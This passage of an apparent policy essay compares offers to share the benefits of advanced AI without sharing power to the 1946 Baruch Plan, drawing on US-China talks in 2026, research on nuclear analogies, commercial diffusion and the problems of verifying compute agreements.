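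| O'Keefe | Mostly companies in the participating states | Those companies, under national regulation | Participants accept regulation, and outsiders lose access to chips | States that make chips keep their advantage. The others hold what they have received. |
| Scher and colleagues | Presumably the present owners, under monitoring | A council of the United States and China | Both stop large training runs, in stages | Each has its own chips, and the United States has more. |
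| AI Futures | Dozens of companies in several countries | The companies, within international limits | The leading companies give up their secrets | All have similar knowledge and can destroy one another's data centres. |

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries should have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive groups and supply-chain barriers that held other countries back. O'Keefe's restrictions on states outside his group are barriers of this kind. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would help poorer countries use the technology. Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their models. Because China is offering benefits itself, it has less reason to accept them as a reward for staying behind in AI.

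The United States and China held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the subject again in September 2026. In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security, which he described as a channel of communication, not a treaty. The talks left out export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

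Xi visited Washington a few days later. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that their countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. *Urgent* (2026), a report on the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence.

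Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had hoped to discuss the warning channel there and to compare methods of testing large models, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this pledge. Its only sentence on AI reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Nine days later neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

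The pledge did not slow the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Ng (2026) also reported, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the disputes over chips were unresolved.

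In these talks, the two countries share hardly any benefits and no power. Each keeps its own systems and decides what to do with them, and neither has to give up anything first. If the talks fail, each will be about as strong as before. That makes the talks easy to accept. They also have one advantage over the 1946 talks, which is that the two main powers are dealing with each other directly, as Stimson had recommended. But they have kept chips, which bring both benefits and power, off the agenda.

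In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments use their next talks to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common testing rules might be a realistic next step because they would restrain companies in both countries without requiring either country to give up its lead, though they would fall far short of joint control.

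### What researchers draw from 1946

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Boudreaux and colleagues warn most directly about sharing benefits without sharing power. They conclude that nobody should expect a nation's rivals to find a proposal fair if it locks in that nation's technological advantage. They doubt that a broad agreement is possible until the major powers share an understanding of what Boudreaux and colleagues call "AI stability" and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

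Applied to rivals, the claim fits the Soviet refusal well, although Stalin probably had other reasons too. It does not hold for every country, since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the advantage of five states and almost all the others joined. Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's offer might therefore appeal to a country that could never build a leading model and already depends on the United States for its defence. It is much less likely to appeal to China.

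Zaidi and Dafoe draw the lesson that secrecy can spoil a government's own deliberations as well as its rivals' trust. There is good evidence for the effect on deliberations, since American officials argued over giving up an arsenal whose size most of them did not know. Toby Ord adds that secrecy did not even protect the American lead. He expects that AI companies with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still lose their key ideas to spies, and that rival teams would stay close behind. A leader in that position has less to offer than it thinks, because others may soon have the technology anyway.

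Zaidi and Dafoe also found that a shock can make radical ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously discussed plans that would normally have looked naive or extreme. Emery-Xu and colleagues have accordingly revived the idea of international control for AI. They also propose a compromise called "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, all would follow rules on its use, and the rest would share the benefits. It might need less intrusive inspection than a complete ban. But Hatz notes a common criticism that such clubs may deepen the divide between states that have the technology and states that do not.

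According to Hatz, comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts, shows mistakes to avoid and widens the range of policies people will consider. Hatz's review was almost certain to find this, because it excluded works that did not engage seriously with a nuclear case. It also covered only publications in English, so it would have missed anything Chinese researchers wrote in Chinese. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that 1946 is a single case. Whether it applies to an offer to share the benefits of AI depends on how much the differences between the technologies change what each side would gain or lose.

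### Companies and customers

The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so Truman could have handed them over if Congress had agreed. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government that wanted to share the benefits would have to pay the companies, compel them or let them sell.

Companies want customers, so the benefits of advanced AI spread without a treaty. People in most countries can already pay to use American models over the internet or download Chinese ones, without promising anything in return. Benefits without power are therefore easy to accept, but governments will not agree to much restraint in exchange for services their citizens can already buy. India similarly got its reactor from Canada without renouncing the bomb.

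A treaty would have to offer something the market does not, such as large data centres in poor countries or a share of the profits from AI. In 2020, O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. This promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, but foreign governments would need a way to enforce it once the profits were made.

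Some of the benefits would also be harder to withdraw than leased reactor fuel. A company can cut off an online service at once, by its own choice or on its government's orders, but a downloaded model keeps working. The country would still need chips to run it, and the model would soon fall behind newer models.

AI also has far more economic value than atomic energy had in 1946, which makes the offer easier for most countries to accept but harder for China. In the worked example, the weaker state valued the completed deal at 100 and its own bomb at 70, so it needed 70 per cent confidence that the leader would keep its word. Suppose AI adds 50 to the value of the deal, but the state could gain the same 50 from its own programme. The deal is then worth 150 and the programme 120, so the state needs 80 per cent confidence. A small country with few chips and engineers, whose own programme would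 be worth only 15, needs just 10 per cent.

The risk of dependence, which already worried Gromyko in 1947, is also greater with AI. If a country relied on foreign AI for much of its office work, medicine and software, the owner of the models could do more damage by withdrawing them than the Authority could have done by refusing to renew a fuel lease. This makes it harder, even for an ally, to accept benefits without power.

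### A lead that may keep growing

Beyond a certain point, more nuclear weapons add little to a country's security. A state with a few hundred bombs that could survive an attack can deter a state with thousands, which is why Britain and France could settle for small arsenals. A country that starts late can therefore still catch up in the ability that matters most, deterring an attack.

The strategic value of AI may not level off like this. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better systems, a small lead could grow into a large one. A country that had given up its own programme might then never catch up, and the leader could hardly make a believable promise not to exploit its advantage. Self-improving AI could therefore produce the kind of large, fast shift in power that, in Powell's account, makes bargaining break down. This is probably the strongest reason for a capable rival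 to refuse an offer that shares the benefits of AI but not the power it brings.

Nobody knows whether AI will develop this way. Scher and colleagues estimated that the American lead was short, which suggests that the leaders had not pulled far ahead by late 2025, although Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. They would make it less dangerous for China to accept a halt under a deal that then failed, at least until AI could help an enemy find and destroy them.

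Some researchers think the weaker side could also protect itself by threatening to attack its rivals' AI infrastructure. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries use such threats to deter each other from seeking superintelligence. The proposal resembles the compute destruction in *AI 2040*. If the threats worked, the major powers would have something like the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues consider necessary, and a country that was behind could accept a share of the benefits with less fear. But the threats also give each country a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make any agreement harder to check.

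Countries also care about status, and sharing benefits does little for it, because being a customer of the United States does not make a country its equal. In one of the works in the review, Barnhart uses the American-Soviet space race to warn that prestige may drive competition between the United States and China.

### Chips, code and inspectors

In some respects, AI agreements would be easier to verify than nuclear ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which few firms can make, and advanced chip factories are very hard to build or hide. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that the difficulties might be no worse than those arms controllers have already handled. That assumes inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the verification methods before they need them.

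Other differences make checking harder. Chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone who has them. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of chips, so a training limit that prevents dangerous models today may not do so in a few years, much as centrifuges later made enrichment plants smaller. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Lilienthal's consultants expected Americans to resent this kind of supervision.

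The leader can avoid some of this by offering other countries the benefits of AI without the power. If it lets them use chips in its own data centres, it can monitor what they do and cut them off. This would make the leader more willing to share but the recipients more dependent.

The recipients would also have to trust the leader to restrain itself. Aschenbrenner's coalition was to promise not to use superintelligence against the countries that accepted its offer. But the same model could help a company write software and help an army plan a cyberattack, and an outsider would have little chance of telling which it was doing. Under the Baruch Plan, other countries could at least have watched the Americans dismantle a bomb. The pledge that Bessent announced in November has the same weakness, since inspecting a drone would not show whether a human had approved its last attack. Benefits without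 power are therefore harder to accept, because the recipient gives up something visible in exchange for a promise it cannot check.

Methods for making AI safer may be the easiest benefit to share, because the leader has its own reasons for wanting its rivals to use them, but sharing even these methods can reveal secrets. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Hatz reports that Ding found sharing complex technologies required close cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

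Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. Their neighbours' restraint was a large part of what most countries gained from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth will not value such restraint very highly. A disaster could quickly change how governments see AI. Scher and colleagues think that leaders should have measures ready to negotiate when that happens, as Byrnes did not when he went to Moscow in 1945.
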